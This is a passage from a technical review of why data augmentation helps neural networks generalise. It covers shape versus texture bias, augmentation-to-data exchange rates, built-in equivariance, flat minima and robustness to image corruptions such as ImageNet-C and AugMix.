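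*Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) extends the multi-view analysis to many classes and more kinds of augmentation. In its model, each class has two features. Most examples contain both, and a few contain only one. Without augmentation, the paper's three-layer network learns only one feature per class, and the random initial weights determine which. The network correctly classifies new examples that contain both features, but misclassifies nearly half of those that contain only one.

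They divide augmentations into three groups:

- Random crops, colour jitter and cutout sometimes remove one of the features. The other feature then has to be enough to predict the label, so the network learns both. Li and colleagues prove that it then classifies single-feature examples correctly too.
- Mixup weakens an image's own features and adds features from another image. The network has to respond more strongly to the true features to reach the same loss. If mixing takes up to 0.2 from their strength of 1 and adds up to 0.2 to the strength of the intruding features, the theorem gives at least three times the response. This makes the network more accurate on noisier data.
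- CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another, combines both effects. SaliencyMix does the same but chooses a rectangle that is likely to contain part of an object.

They trained two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and DenseNet-121, on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. Test accuracies, in percent, were:

| Augmentation | CIFAR-100, VGG | CIFAR-100, DenseNet | Tiny-ImageNet, VGG | Tiny-ImageNet, DenseNet |
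|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.69 | 73.75 | 50.65 | 62.28 |
| Colour jitter | 64.20 | 74.34 | 51.12 | 62.92 |
| Cutout | 66.86 | 77.60 | 54.56 | 64.63 |
| Random crops | 69.27 | 77.83 | 56.22 | 65.32 |
| Mixup | 67.41 | 75.55 | 54.93 | 64.93 |
| CutMix | 71.53 | 79.24 | 59.13 | 68.20 |
| SaliencyMix | 71.69 | 79.38 | 59.33 | 68.31 |
| Random crops and mixup | 71.39 | 79.59 | 58.92 | 68.05 |

The combined methods did best, as the theory predicts. But under the theorem for mixing, accuracy on ordinary data should stay the same, whereas mixup raised it by 1.8 to 4.3 percentage points. Either the test images vary in ways that the model of ordinary data leaves out, or mixup also helps in some other way. Accuracy alone also can't show which features a network has learned, and other effects, such as flatter minima or gradient noise, might produce the same ranking of methods.

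Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. They tested versions of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on images that isolate either the shape or the texture of an object. Networks trained by mixing image pairs or masking regions made more use of both cues, although half of these networks were also trained on images with distorted textures.

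### How far the proofs are from real images

Both proofs assume that features are perpendicular and occupy separate patches, so learning one feature does not affect learning another. But in a photograph, an ear's shape and the texture of its fur occupy the same pixels. Li and colleagues support the multi-view assumption with heat maps in which a trained network responds to different parts of an aeroplane, such as its nose and tail. The heat maps make the assumption plausible for aeroplanes, but they do not show that either part is enough on its own to identify the aeroplane.

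The proof by Shen and colleagues also requires noise vectors that are nearly perpendicular to each other, so $d$ must be much larger than $n^2$. In their example of suitable parameters, $n = d^{0.33}$, so a thousand training examples would need patches of more than a billion numbers each. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of only 3,072 numbers each. The proof also covers only networks with few filters, and only until the network first fits the training set. The network might still learn the rare features with longer training, though Shen and colleagues expect the gradients to stay small.

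The assumptions about augmentation are also idealised. Shen and colleagues assume that augmentation makes all features exactly equally common. Flips can do this for left-facing and right-facing cows, but no standard transformation turns a common breed of cow into a rare one. Li and colleagues assume that augmentation removes either of a class's two features with equal probability and leaves the other intact. If it removes one kind of feature much more often, the same mechanism can make the network depend more on the other kind.

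### Cropping and texture

A random crop often cuts through an object's outline but leaves plenty of its texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated the two cues with images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Shape bias is the percentage of answers that match the shape, out of all answers that match either cue. It was 95.9% for people and 22.1% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

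Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured how much cropping contributes to this difference. They trained four networks with either standard random crops, which can cover as little as 8% of the image, or a fixed crop from the centre:

| Network | Shape bias, random crops | Shape bias, centre crops | ImageNet accuracy, random crops | ImageNet accuracy, centre crops |
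|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 28.2% | 37.5% | 56.4% | 50.7% |
| VGG16 | 11.2% | 15.8% | 71.8% | 62.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.5% | 28.4% | 76.6% | 70.7% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.1% | 27.9% | 80.3% | 77.3% |

Random crops lowered the shape bias of every network, but they also raised its accuracy on ordinary photographs. Whether the features became worse therefore depends on the test images. Texture predicts the class well on ImageNet but is little help with a line drawing. (By the same reasoning, crops that often cut out the animal could increase a network's reliance on the background.)

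Augmentation can also make texture less useful. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, keeping the overall shapes but replacing the textures. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for one trained on ordinary photographs, but training on both sets and then fine-tuning on the ordinary photographs gave 76.7%. They also trained a network that could only use evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels. The correct class was among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary photographs but only 10% of repainted ones. A network can therefore often classify ordinary ImageNet photographs from small patches, without learning larger shapes.

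Hermann and colleagues got a similar shift without using paintings. Training a ResNet-50 with added colour distortion, blur and noise raised its shape bias from 19.5% to 36.1%. Requiring each crop to cover at least 64% of the image raised it to 48.7%, and stronger augmentation with longer training raised it to 62.2%. Accuracy on sketches rose from 22.4% to 30.5%, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

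A network with a low shape bias can still learn about shape. Hermann and colleagues trained a simple classifier on AlexNet's internal features. For images whose shape and texture conflicted, it identified the shape with 77.9% accuracy and the texture with 65.6%. AlexNet's later layers discarded some of the shape information. Augmentation may therefore affect both which features these networks learn and which they use in the final decision. The proofs do not separate these two effects.

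### Newer vision models

Shape biases near 20% are no longer typical of large vision models. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reported 87% for a model trained on about four billion images. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), models that answer questions about images mostly scored between 53% and 74%. In *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026), many of 25 vision transformers, which split an image into patches and learn which patches to combine, remained accurate on texturised images, which indicates that they use shape. These models also differ from earlier ones in architecture and training data, so the change is not evidence about augmentation alone. However, standard vision encoders still showed a preference for texture on a modified Tiny-ImageNet in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*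 (2026).

Later work also casts doubt on the original measurements. Kim and colleagues found that when ImageNet-trained convolutional networks could choose among all their classes, they recognised the shape in only 4% of the conflicting images and the texture in 21%. The ratio of two such low numbers is a poor measure of what a network can recognise. With clearer images and a new score, a ResNet-50 had almost no preference between shape and texture. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) criticises the original images because the conflicting texture also fills the background. Masking that background raised the shape bias of ordinary networks by about as much as training on stylised images did.

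In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed cues from images instead of setting them against each other. A ResNet-50 trained with basic augmentation kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the image into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffled the pieces. They conclude that it relied mainly on local shape, such as the outlines of small parts. With a modern training recipe, the same architecture kept 62% after shuffling. Stronger augmentation is one likely reason, but the recipe also included longer training and other regularisation.

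Evidence that augmentation can shift networks towards shape has held up better than the claim that they start out strongly biased towards texture. On the new benchmark, Kim and colleagues found significantly higher shape preference in networks trained with stylised images, texture distortions, or mixing and masking. All the networks they compared were trained with random crops, so the comparison did not retest the effect of cropping.

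The order of the transformations can also matter. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, began training with blurred, low-contrast images with little colour and gradually moved to normal ones, imitating how human vision develops. This raised the shape bias of a ResNet-50 from 34% to between 70% and 90%, depending on the settings. The settings that gave 70% also raised accuracy on ordinary photographs from 63.0% to 65.0%. When they shuffled the same levels of blur, contrast and colour across the training run, the shape bias was lower. The augmented risk averaged over the run cannot explain this difference, because shuffling leaves that average unchanged. In the original order, the preference for shape appeared early and remained fairly stable as the images became sharper, as one would expect if features learned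 early leave less gradient for others.

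## Whether invariance explains the benefit

If augmentation helped only by making a network invariant, a network with the symmetry built in should gain as much without augmentation. Transformations unrelated to any symmetry of the task should not help, and neither should augmented images when the training method does not push the network to treat them alike. Each of these predictions has failed in at least one experiment, although results for networks with built-in symmetry vary considerably.

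### Measuring augmentation in extra images

Geiping and colleagues first asked how many additional real images would raise accuracy as much as an augmentation does. They trained a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on subsets of CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but about 194,000 training images after cleaning. Accuracy rose with the number of images $x$ roughly along a curve of the form $f(x) = ax^{-c} + b$. They fitted one such curve, $f_{\text{ref}}$, to networks trained without augmentation and another, $f_{\text{aug}}$, to networks trained with a given augmentation. The exchange rate is

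$$v(x) = f_{\text{ref}}^{-1}\big(f_{\text{aug}}(x)\big) - x.$$

The benefit of augmentation, measured in extra images, is the number of images needed without augmentation to match the accuracy that augmentation gives with $x$ images, minus $x$.

TrivialAugment, the scheme mentioned earlier of fourteen distortions with flips and crops, was worth about 100,000 extra images on a dataset of 50,000. Its value peaked at that size and fell quickly as the dataset grew. Horizontal flips alone were worth less at their peak but stayed useful up to about 350,000 images, although this figure is extrapolated well beyond the available data. The bias-variance trade-off discussed earlier for approximate symmetries predicts such a pattern.

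Geiping and colleagues also calculated exchange rates for 48,000 images by interpolating between the measured accuracies of networks trained without augmentation. The value for TrivialAugment fell outside the measured range, so they extrapolated it from a fitted curve.

| Augmentation | Equivalent dataset size | Extra images |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal flips | 1.88 times | 42,000 |
| Vertical flips | 1.25 times | 12,000 |
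| Random crops | 2.59 times | 76,000 |
| Horizontal flips and crops | 3.79 times | 134,000 |
| TrivialAugment with flips and crops | 4.00 times | 144,000 |
| Colour jitter | 0.93 times | −3,000 |
| Blur | 0.76 times | −12,000 |

TrivialAugment gets 144,000 extra images here, well above the earlier figure of 100,000 at nearly the same dataset size. Exchange rates are this sensitive because accuracy rises slowly once a dataset is large, so a small difference in accuracy corresponds to many images. They also depend on the length of training, which was 60,000 steps for every dataset size. The broad pattern is more reliable than the individual numbers, since it stayed the same under four other formulas for the curve. Flips and crops provided most of the value at this size, and the fourteen distortions added little on ordinary test images. (On corrupted test images, the ranking is very different.)

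Wider versions of the ResNet gained more from augmentation. Among other architectures, a ConvMixer gained a lot and a Swin Transformer gained little. Geiping and colleagues suggest that the Swin Transformer has less to learn from augmentation because its design already has many vision-specific features. This explanation makes sense if augmentation and architecture are substitutes, but the comparison is weak evidence for it because the Swin Transformer may simply have trained badly. In their set-up, it reached only 77.9% on CIFAR-10 even with strong augmentation, while the ConvMixer reached 94.6%.

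### Networks with flips built in

To test invariance directly, Geiping and colleagues built networks that are exactly invariant to horizontal flips and trained them without augmentation. They used three constructions, all based on the same ResNet-18 and with the same number of base parameters:

- Prediction averaging runs the network on an image and its mirror image and averages the two predictions, both in training and at test time.
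- Orbit selection uses a fixed rule to choose either the image or its mirror image before the network sees it.
- A steerable network constrains the convolutional filters themselves, so that the symmetry holds throughout the network.

All three invariant networks did better than a plain ResNet-18 trained without augmentation. On small and medium datasets, a plain ResNet-18 trained with random flips did better still, but the invariant networks caught up as the dataset grew. Invariance could therefore account for the whole benefit of flips on large datasets, but not on smaller ones.

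Differences at test time do not explain this result. The network with prediction averaging processes each test image twice and the augmented network only once, which should give prediction averaging an advantage. Its training objective may put it at a disadvantage, however, since Botev and colleagues found that a loss on averaged predictions lowers accuracy. That could explain part of the gap for prediction averaging, but not for orbit selection, where the network processes only one version of each image.

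### Augmentation without a matching symmetry

Vertical flips helped as much as 12,000 extra images on CINIC-10, even though upside-down photographs of cats and lorries are rare. Geiping and colleagues looked for a cleaner case, in which the augmented images could not belong to the data. They took one image from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and made each class consist of all the rotations of its image. They trained the network to identify the image from some random rotations and tested it on others.

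No rotation turns a picture into its mirror image or crops it, so flips and crops always produce images outside this dataset. Both still lowered the test error, and crops lowered it substantially. Crops also helped when the test images were rotations of ten new pictures, one from each original class.

This rules out the idea that augmentation must imitate a symmetry of the data, but invariance may still play a role. In these experiments, a crop shifts the picture by up to four pixels in each direction. Rotating a picture by 10 degrees moves a point 12 pixels from the centre by about two pixels, so a network that tolerates small shifts may also cope better with unfamiliar rotations. The augmented images also never conflict with the labels. The mirror image of one picture is not a rotation of any of the others, so the network loses nothing by learning to treat a picture and its mirror image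 alike.

### Gradient noise and flat minima

Geiping and colleagues attribute the rest of the benefit to randomness. Each fresh transformation changes the gradient a little, and many researchers think that noisy gradients lead training towards flat minima, where small changes to the weights keep the loss low. Models at flat minima often generalise well.

They tested the first part of this argument by training ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different ways of drawing the augmented views. At intervals they froze the network and measured how much the gradient varied between random batches. After training, they measured how far they could move the weights in random directions before the loss on the original images reached 1.0. A longer distance means a flatter minimum. Both measurements adjust for the scale of each filter, because in many networks one can shrink a filter without changing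 the output.

Without augmentation, the gradients were noisier at the start, but the noise faded quickly as the network fitted its training data. With fresh random augmentation, it persisted. The values at the end of training were:

| Views of each image | Flips and crops: noise | Flips and crops: flatness | TrivialAugment: noise | TrivialAugment: flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh views | 24.7 | 16.3 | 31.3 | 20.1 |
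| Fresh views, several in each batch | 15.7 | 11.9 | 25.5 | 16.1 |
| Four fixed views | 13.6 | 10.1 | 22.7 | 16.3 |
| Four fixed views, all in each batch | 10.3 | 8.2 | 14.1 | 10.4 |

Without augmentation, the noise was 13.2 and the flatness 11.4. Noisier training almost always ended in flatter minima. The rows use the same kinds of transformation, so the differences between them come from how the views are drawn. This is good evidence that randomness affects which minimum the network finds.

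The link from flatness to accuracy is much weaker. Four fixed views with flips and crops led to a slightly sharper minimum than no augmentation. Yet on CINIC-10, four fixed views of this kind made 48,000 images as useful as about 141,000 unaugmented ones, compared with 182,000 for fresh views. Most of the gain therefore did not need a flatter minimum. Fort and colleagues also found that averaging many views per step slightly raised accuracy, although the table suggests that this averaging makes minima sharper.

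Flatness is at most a partial explanation, perhaps for the difference between fixed and fresh views. For most augmentations, flatness rose with the number of extra images the augmentation was worth, but TrivialAugment gave flat minima at every dataset size, whether or not it improved accuracy. Geiping and colleagues suggest that these minima may be "artificially" flat. In a MobileNetV2, a smaller convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-100, flips and crops left the noise at 46.4 and the flatness at 7.8.

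### Weight decay and dropout

A comparison by Hernández-García and König is evidence that augmentation does more than reduce overfitting in a generic way that other regularisers could match. They trained standard convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with and without weight decay and dropout, and with different amounts of augmentation. Networks with augmentation alone mostly matched or beat networks that had all three. The other hyperparameters did not favour augmentation, because they came from earlier papers, where they had been tuned with weight decay and dropout in place.

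Hernández-García and König then reduced the training data and changed the depth of the networks without retuning anything. Networks that relied on weight decay and dropout often lost more accuracy than those with augmentation alone. This shows that augmentation needs less retuning. Weight decay might still help if it were retuned, since its best strength changes with the size of the dataset and the network.

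If augmentation worked only by limiting how much a network can fit, these regularisers should have been able to replace it. Unlike them, augmentation penalises the kinds of sensitivity that the designer chooses. The comparison therefore suggests that the benefit depends partly on which transformations are used, even though the experiment with rotated pictures shows that they need not be symmetries of the data.

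### Built-in symmetry on larger datasets

Flips form the smallest possible symmetry group, and a network can learn them from two versions of each image. Rotations in three dimensions are a harder test. In *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) used a simulated physics problem in which a network predicts the next positions of several rigid objects as they fall and collide. The task is exactly equivariant, because rotating, shifting or reflecting the whole scene, including the direction of gravity, changes the correct prediction in the same way.

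One study compared an ordinary transformer with the Geometric Algebra Transformer, which is designed to be equivariant to rotations. It kept the training budget fixed and varied the number of distinct examples, so training ranged from hundreds of thousands of passes over a small dataset to a single pass over a large one. On small datasets, the equivariant transformer far outperformed the ordinary one trained without augmentation. With augmentation, the ordinary transformer closed the gap after thousands of passes, because it had by then seen each example in thousands of orientations.

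In a single pass, augmentation made no difference. Each example then appears once, in one orientation, whether or not the program has rotated it. The equivariant transformer still had the lower loss for the same amount of computation. In separate experiments with practically unlimited data, Brehmer and colleagues fitted the best achievable loss at a budget of $C$ arithmetic operations:

$$L_{\text{ordinary}} = \frac{1.03}{C^{0.268}}, \qquad L_{\text{equivariant}} = \frac{0.14}{C^{0.236}}.$$

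By these formulas, the ordinary transformer's loss is 2.3 times the equivariant one's at $C = 10^{16}$ and 1.8 times at $C = 10^{19}$. If the formulas held exactly, the curves would meet near $10^{27}$ operations, but the exponents are uncertain enough that the advantage may not be shrinking at all. The advantage also depends on measuring compute in operations rather than hours. Two models with the same nominal operation count could differ tenfold in training time, and the equivariant transformer runs less efficiently on current hardware. Brehmer and colleagues note that some leading models of protein folding and molecular shape have dropped built-in equivariance in favour of augmentation.

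Gerhartz, Lippmann and Hamprecht (2025), in *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization*, made a similar comparison on molecules. Their equivariant networks describe each atom's surroundings in that atom's own coordinate frame, which turns with the molecule, so rotating the molecule leaves the description unchanged. The augmented versions had no such frames and were trained on randomly rotated molecules instead. The equivariant networks' error fell faster as the amount of data grew, but the augmented networks had lower error when data were scarce.

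People usually expect built-in symmetry to help most when data are scarce. In these studies, that holds only against networks without augmentation. Against augmented networks, the trend is the opposite:

| Study | Symmetry | Small datasets | Large datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geiping and colleagues | Horizontal flips | Augmentation better | About equal |
| Brehmer and colleagues | Rotations, shifts and reflections in space | About equal | Built-in symmetry better |
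| Gerhartz and colleagues | Rotations and reflections in space | Augmentation better | Built-in symmetry improves faster |

For the physics task, the number of passes explains much of the trend, since a network cannot learn about other orientations from an example it sees only once. This does not explain the trend for flips, because even the largest CINIC-10 runs used each image about 40 times. It is less clear why augmentation does better on small datasets. The kernel theory described earlier does not explain this, because with fixed features, augmenting over a whole group is equivalent to building in the invariance. The difference must therefore come from how networks learn their features, from the optimisation, or from side effects of the constrained architectures.

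### Averaging at test time

Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, appears to contradict these results, with an augmented network that fails almost completely. The inputs are points in a ring, and the label alternates with the angle, so that a rotation by $360/n$ degrees never changes it. The question is how the saving from built-in symmetry grows with the number of rotations $n$. If $N$ is the number of examples that a network needs to reach 80% accuracy, the exchange rate here is the slope of

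$$\log_2\!\big(N_{\text{plain}}/N_{\text{built-in}}\big) \quad\text{against}\quad \log_2 n.$$

A slope of 1 means that doubling the number of rotations doubles the saving, as the theory for kernel methods predicts.

With 12 rotations, the network with the symmetry built in needed 400 examples and the plain network needed 6,400. The estimated slope was 1.28, but its 95% interval is −0.63 to 1.72 when variation between training runs is included. A smaller experiment with more finely spaced sample sizes gave a slope of −0.82, with an even wider interval. The study, which Adly presents as exploratory, therefore does not establish the exchange rate.

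The augmented network usually failed to reach 80% accuracy with three or more rotations, whatever the sample size. But its training differed from ordinary augmentation because the loss was applied to the average of the network's outputs over all $n$ rotated copies, which didn't require the output on each copy to be right. At test time, the network was given only one copy. Suppose a positive output means class 1, and the outputs on four copies of a class 1 example are 10, −2, −2 and −2. Their average is 1, so the example counts as correct in training, although the network is wrong on three of the four copies.

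When Adly averaged the outputs at test time as well, the augmented network matched the built-in one exactly, with identical validation curves. The two had to match because the built-in network also averages its outputs over the rotations, so both were running the same computation. The experiment shows that a network trained so that its average output is correct needs averaging at test time. It provides little evidence about ordinary augmentation, which computes the loss on each copy separately. The exact match would not hold for networks that build the symmetry into their internal layers.

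The most useful part of the study is a control network with the wrong symmetry, which averaged over the same number of rotations but at 0.7 times the correct angles. Its saving grew more slowly with $n$ than that of the network with the correct symmetry, and the slopes differed by 1.97 (interval 0.79 to 3.26). The control may even have done worse than a network with no symmetry, but the interval for that comparison includes zero.

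At first sight this conflicts with the rotated pictures, where unrelated transformations helped. The difference lies in what the transformations do to the labels. Rotating a point in the ring by the wrong angle often moves it into a region with the opposite label, and the network must still give both points the same output. Flipping or cropping a picture never turned it into a member of another class. (Adly also tried weight decay in place of symmetry. The slope was −0.04, so it gave no growing saving.)

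### How invariant augmented networks become

Nowara, Rackers and colleagues (2025), in *Do we need equivariant models for molecule generation?*, measured how much symmetry a network learns from augmentation. Their network removes noise from a three-dimensional image of a molecule, so its output should rotate with its input. To compare outputs across rotations $R$, one can rotate each of them back and look at $g_R = R^{-1}f(Rx)$. For squared error, the augmented loss then splits into two parts:

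$$\mathbb{E}_R\,\|g_R - y\|^2 = \big\|\mathbb{E}_R[g_R] - y\big\|^2 + \mathbb{E}_R\,\big\|g_R - \mathbb{E}_R[g_R]\big\|^2.$$

This adapts the earlier variance penalty to outputs that should rotate with the input. The second part, the equivariance error, is zero for an exactly equivariant network.

A convolutional network trained with random rotations soon had an equivariance error well below its reconstruction error, even with only 11,000 molecules (1% of the dataset). Augmentation explains only part of this, because a network trained without rotations also had an equivariance error below its reconstruction error, while an untrained one did not. Removing noise depends mostly on nearby atoms, so learning to do it well may in itself make a network somewhat consistent under rotation.

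The network's internal features changed far more than its outputs when a molecule was rotated, although augmentation made them somewhat more consistent. Nowara and colleagues conclude that the network learns to handle each orientation separately instead of recognising a rotated molecule as the same object. An equivariant network gave identical representations across orientations. Augmentation can therefore make a network's outputs nearly symmetric without making its internal computation symmetric.

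Small inconsistencies matter more when the network runs many times in a row. To generate new molecules, it starts from a known one, then repeatedly adds and removes noise. For the full network, with 111 million parameters, rotating the starting molecule lowered the share of stable results only from 72% to 71%. The share fell from 67% to 64% for a network with 28 million parameters and from 75% to 70% for one trained on half the data. The distributions of chemical properties shifted in the same pattern. Rotation didn't affect the equivariant network, but only 41% of the molecules it produced were stable. It had 0.5 million parameters because larger versions took too long to train, so this comparison mostly reflects how much computation equivariant layers need.

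In one test, augmentation also made predictions more consistent but slightly less accurate. Networks learned to predict how far a molecule's shape departs from a sphere while learning to remove noise. With augmentation, the predictions for different orientations of the same molecule had a correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.64 without it. The correlation between predictions and true values was 0.84 with augmentation and 0.89 without. The network trained without augmentation may have been more accurate because the accuracy test used molecules in their usual orientations.

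Image classifiers trained with augmentation are also not fully invariant. *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (Huang, Flinth and Gerken, 2026) builds on the known result that the average prediction of an ensemble of infinitely many networks is exactly equivariant if the distribution of initial weights has no preferred orientation and training uses every rotation equally. Each network makes errors that depend on orientation, but these cancel in the average. Stochastic weight averaging approximates the ensemble with less computation by averaging the weights of a single network at several points near the end of training. At that stage the weights fluctuate around a minimum, and averaging removes much of the fluctuation, including the part that breaks the symmetry.

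For very wide, well-trained networks, a lower bound can be derived on how much averaging reduces the loss from broken symmetry relative to the total loss. In one test with four rotations, the reduction factor for this loss should be at least 1.31 times the factor for the total loss. The measured ratio rose above this bound when averaging lasted long enough.

Huang and colleagues trained networks on real images rotated by multiples of 90 degrees and measured the share of each image's four versions that received the most common prediction for that image. Weight averaging raised this share in every set-up, by up to 8.14 percentage points. So in the set-up with the largest gain, more than 8% of predictions must have disagreed with the most common one before averaging, even though the networks had been trained on all four rotations.

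Networks whose consistency improved more also tended to gain more accuracy, which Huang and colleagues interpret as a sign that much of the accuracy gain comes from better invariance. But a network that classifies more rotated versions of an image correctly will also give them the same label more often, whatever the cause. On ImageNet-100, a smaller version of ImageNet, one network became more consistent while its accuracy fell. Averaging weights may also improve accuracy by reducing noise or finding a flatter minimum, so it doesn't isolate the effect of invariance.

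### Augmented views without pressure towards invariance

Self-supervised learning offers a more direct way to separate the effects of augmented data from those of invariance. In one common form, a network learns to give similar representations to several transformed views of an unlabelled image. This objective explicitly rewards invariance, and researchers long assumed that this was why such methods need strong augmentation.

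Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024) tested the assumption in *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*, using DINOv2, a method for training large vision models. Normally each view of an image gets its own random changes of colour, blur and so on, and the network has to ignore the differences. In their modified version, all the views of an image shared the same changes, so the network still trained on distorted images, but training no longer pushed it to become invariant to the distortions.

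The resulting representations were nearly as good as those from standard training. Moutakanni and colleagues conclude that these augmentations help mainly by enlarging and diversifying the training data, and that the pressure towards invariance is secondary. They also removed the distortions and kept only crops and masking. This too came close to standard training on a large enough dataset, but performance dropped more on smaller ones. That fits the idea that augmentation partly substitutes for more data, and it agrees with the falling exchange rate of TrivialAugment on CINIC-10.

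The experiment still encouraged some invariance. The views were different crops of the same image, so the network had to learn representations that change little from one part of a picture to another. The result therefore applies better to changes of colour and blur than to crops, which were the most useful single transformation in the CINIC-10 measurements.

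## Why augmentation helps under distribution shift, and how far

In most of the experiments so far, the test images came from the same distribution as the training images. Under distribution shift they don't, and augmentation could help in two ways. It could widen the training distribution to cover the shifted inputs, so that a blurred test photograph resembles something the network has trained on. It could also lead the network to rely on features that survive many kinds of change, which would make it insensitive even to changes that never occurred in training.

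If augmentation helps through coverage, gains should be large when the test images resemble the augmented ones and disappear when they don't. If it helps by making the network less sensitive in general, gains should carry over to unfamiliar changes, except those that damage the features the network now relies on. The two explanations can't be separated in a linear model. The earlier model that put no weight on a jittered coordinate is unaffected by changes of any size in that coordinate, however small the jitter was in training. But a deep network's output can be flat across the range of its augmented training copies and vary sharply outside it, so only experiments can tell the explanations apart.

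### Measuring robustness to corruptions

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation photographs to make a test set called ImageNet-C. The corruptions are kinds of noise, blur, weather (such as fog and snow) and digital damage (such as JPEG compression), each at five levels of severity. If $E_{s,c}$ is a network's error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, its corruption error is

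$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^5 E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^5 E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the average. The mean of these ratios over all 15 corruptions, in percent, is the mean corruption error (mCE). A ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7, so its error on corrupted images was on average about 77% of AlexNet's. On clean images its error was 55% of AlexNet's, so clean accuracy had improved more than robustness.

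Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 corruptions themselves. They cite earlier work in which training on one type of blur did not make a network robust to other types, a result the coverage explanation predicts.

### AugMix

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, looked for robustness to corruptions that a network had never seen. They used simple operations such as rotating, shifting and posterising (reducing the number of colour levels), and left out any that overlapped with the 15 corruptions. For each training image, AugMix does the following:

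1. Make three copies and apply a different random chain of one to three operations to each.
2. Average the three results with random weights that add up to 1.
3. Average the outcome with the original image, again with a random weight. This keeps the picture recognisable, which long chains of distortions alone often do not.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 to get a second mixed image.
5. Compute the network's class probabilities for the original, $p_0$, and for the two mixed images, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and minimise

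$$\ell(p_0, y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_0; p_1; p_2), \qquad \mathrm{JS} = \tfrac13\sum_{j=0}^{2}\mathrm{KL}(p_j\,\|\,M), \quad M = \tfrac13(p_0+p_1+p_2).$$

The second term is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the three predictions agree. The loss compares the label only with the prediction for the original image, so the mixed images affect training only by encouraging consistent predictions. AugMix thus makes the penalty on varying outputs explicit, as Botev and colleagues later did with a different divergence.

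With a wide residual network, the error rates on the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were:

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops | 26.9% | 53.3% |
| One random chain per image | 17.0% | 43.6% |
| One random chain and consistency loss | 14.7% | 40.8% |
| Mixed chains | 13.1% | 39.8% |
| Mixed chains and consistency loss (AugMix) | 11.2% | 35.9% |

The random chains alone produced more than half of the gain on each dataset. On ImageNet, AugMix lowered a ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) from 80.6 to 68.4 and its clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%.

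Better accuracy on ordinary images does not guarantee robustness to corrupted ones. Averaged over four networks, cutout and CutMix slightly lowered the error on clean CIFAR-10 images but raised the error on CIFAR-10-C, the corrupted version of the test set, from 29.0% to just over 30%.

### High and low frequencies

Training a network on one kind of image change can make it worse at handling another. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues explained such trade-offs in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) using the Fourier transform, which writes an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the picture and make up its broad areas of light and colour, while high-frequency waves make up the fine detail. Natural images consist mostly of low frequencies. Random noise contains all frequencies equally, so it has a larger share of high frequencies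 than a photograph does. Fog and changes of contrast mainly affect low frequencies.

They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with flips and crops, then again with added Gaussian noise, and again with AutoAugment, a varied set of transformations that an automatic search had selected for accuracy on ordinary images. Accuracies, averaged over the five severities, were:

| Test images | Flips and crops | With noise | With AutoAugment |
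|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 78.3% |
| JPEG compression | 80.1% | 90.8% | 81.4% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 89.8% | 70.7% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 94.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 95.3% |
| All corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 86.1% |

Noise training helped with compression and pixelation, so its benefit extended beyond noise. But it lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points in fog and by 25 under changed contrast. Yin and colleagues attribute both effects to the network relying less on high frequencies and more on low ones. When they added noise only at the very lowest frequencies, the noise-trained network had more than twice the error rate of the network trained without noise. The pattern isn't perfect, since noise training also slightly lowered accuracy on motion blur, which mostly removes high-frequency detail.

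The measured benefit of noise training depends on the metric. Noise training raised average accuracy by almost six points, but it only lowered the mCE, calculated here relative to the network trained with flips and crops, from 100 to 98. The mCE fell so little partly because it averages error ratios, and the error in fog nearly tripled, from 10% to 28%.

Frequency does not explain everything, because training on noise that matches a corruption's average spectrum does not always protect against that corruption. Training on noise with the same frequency profile as fog lowered accuracy in the most severe fog from 74.3% to 46.3%. Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can ignore high frequencies but not low ones, which carry too much of the image.

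AutoAugment improved accuracy on every corruption except pixelation, which suggested that variety was the way around these trade-offs.

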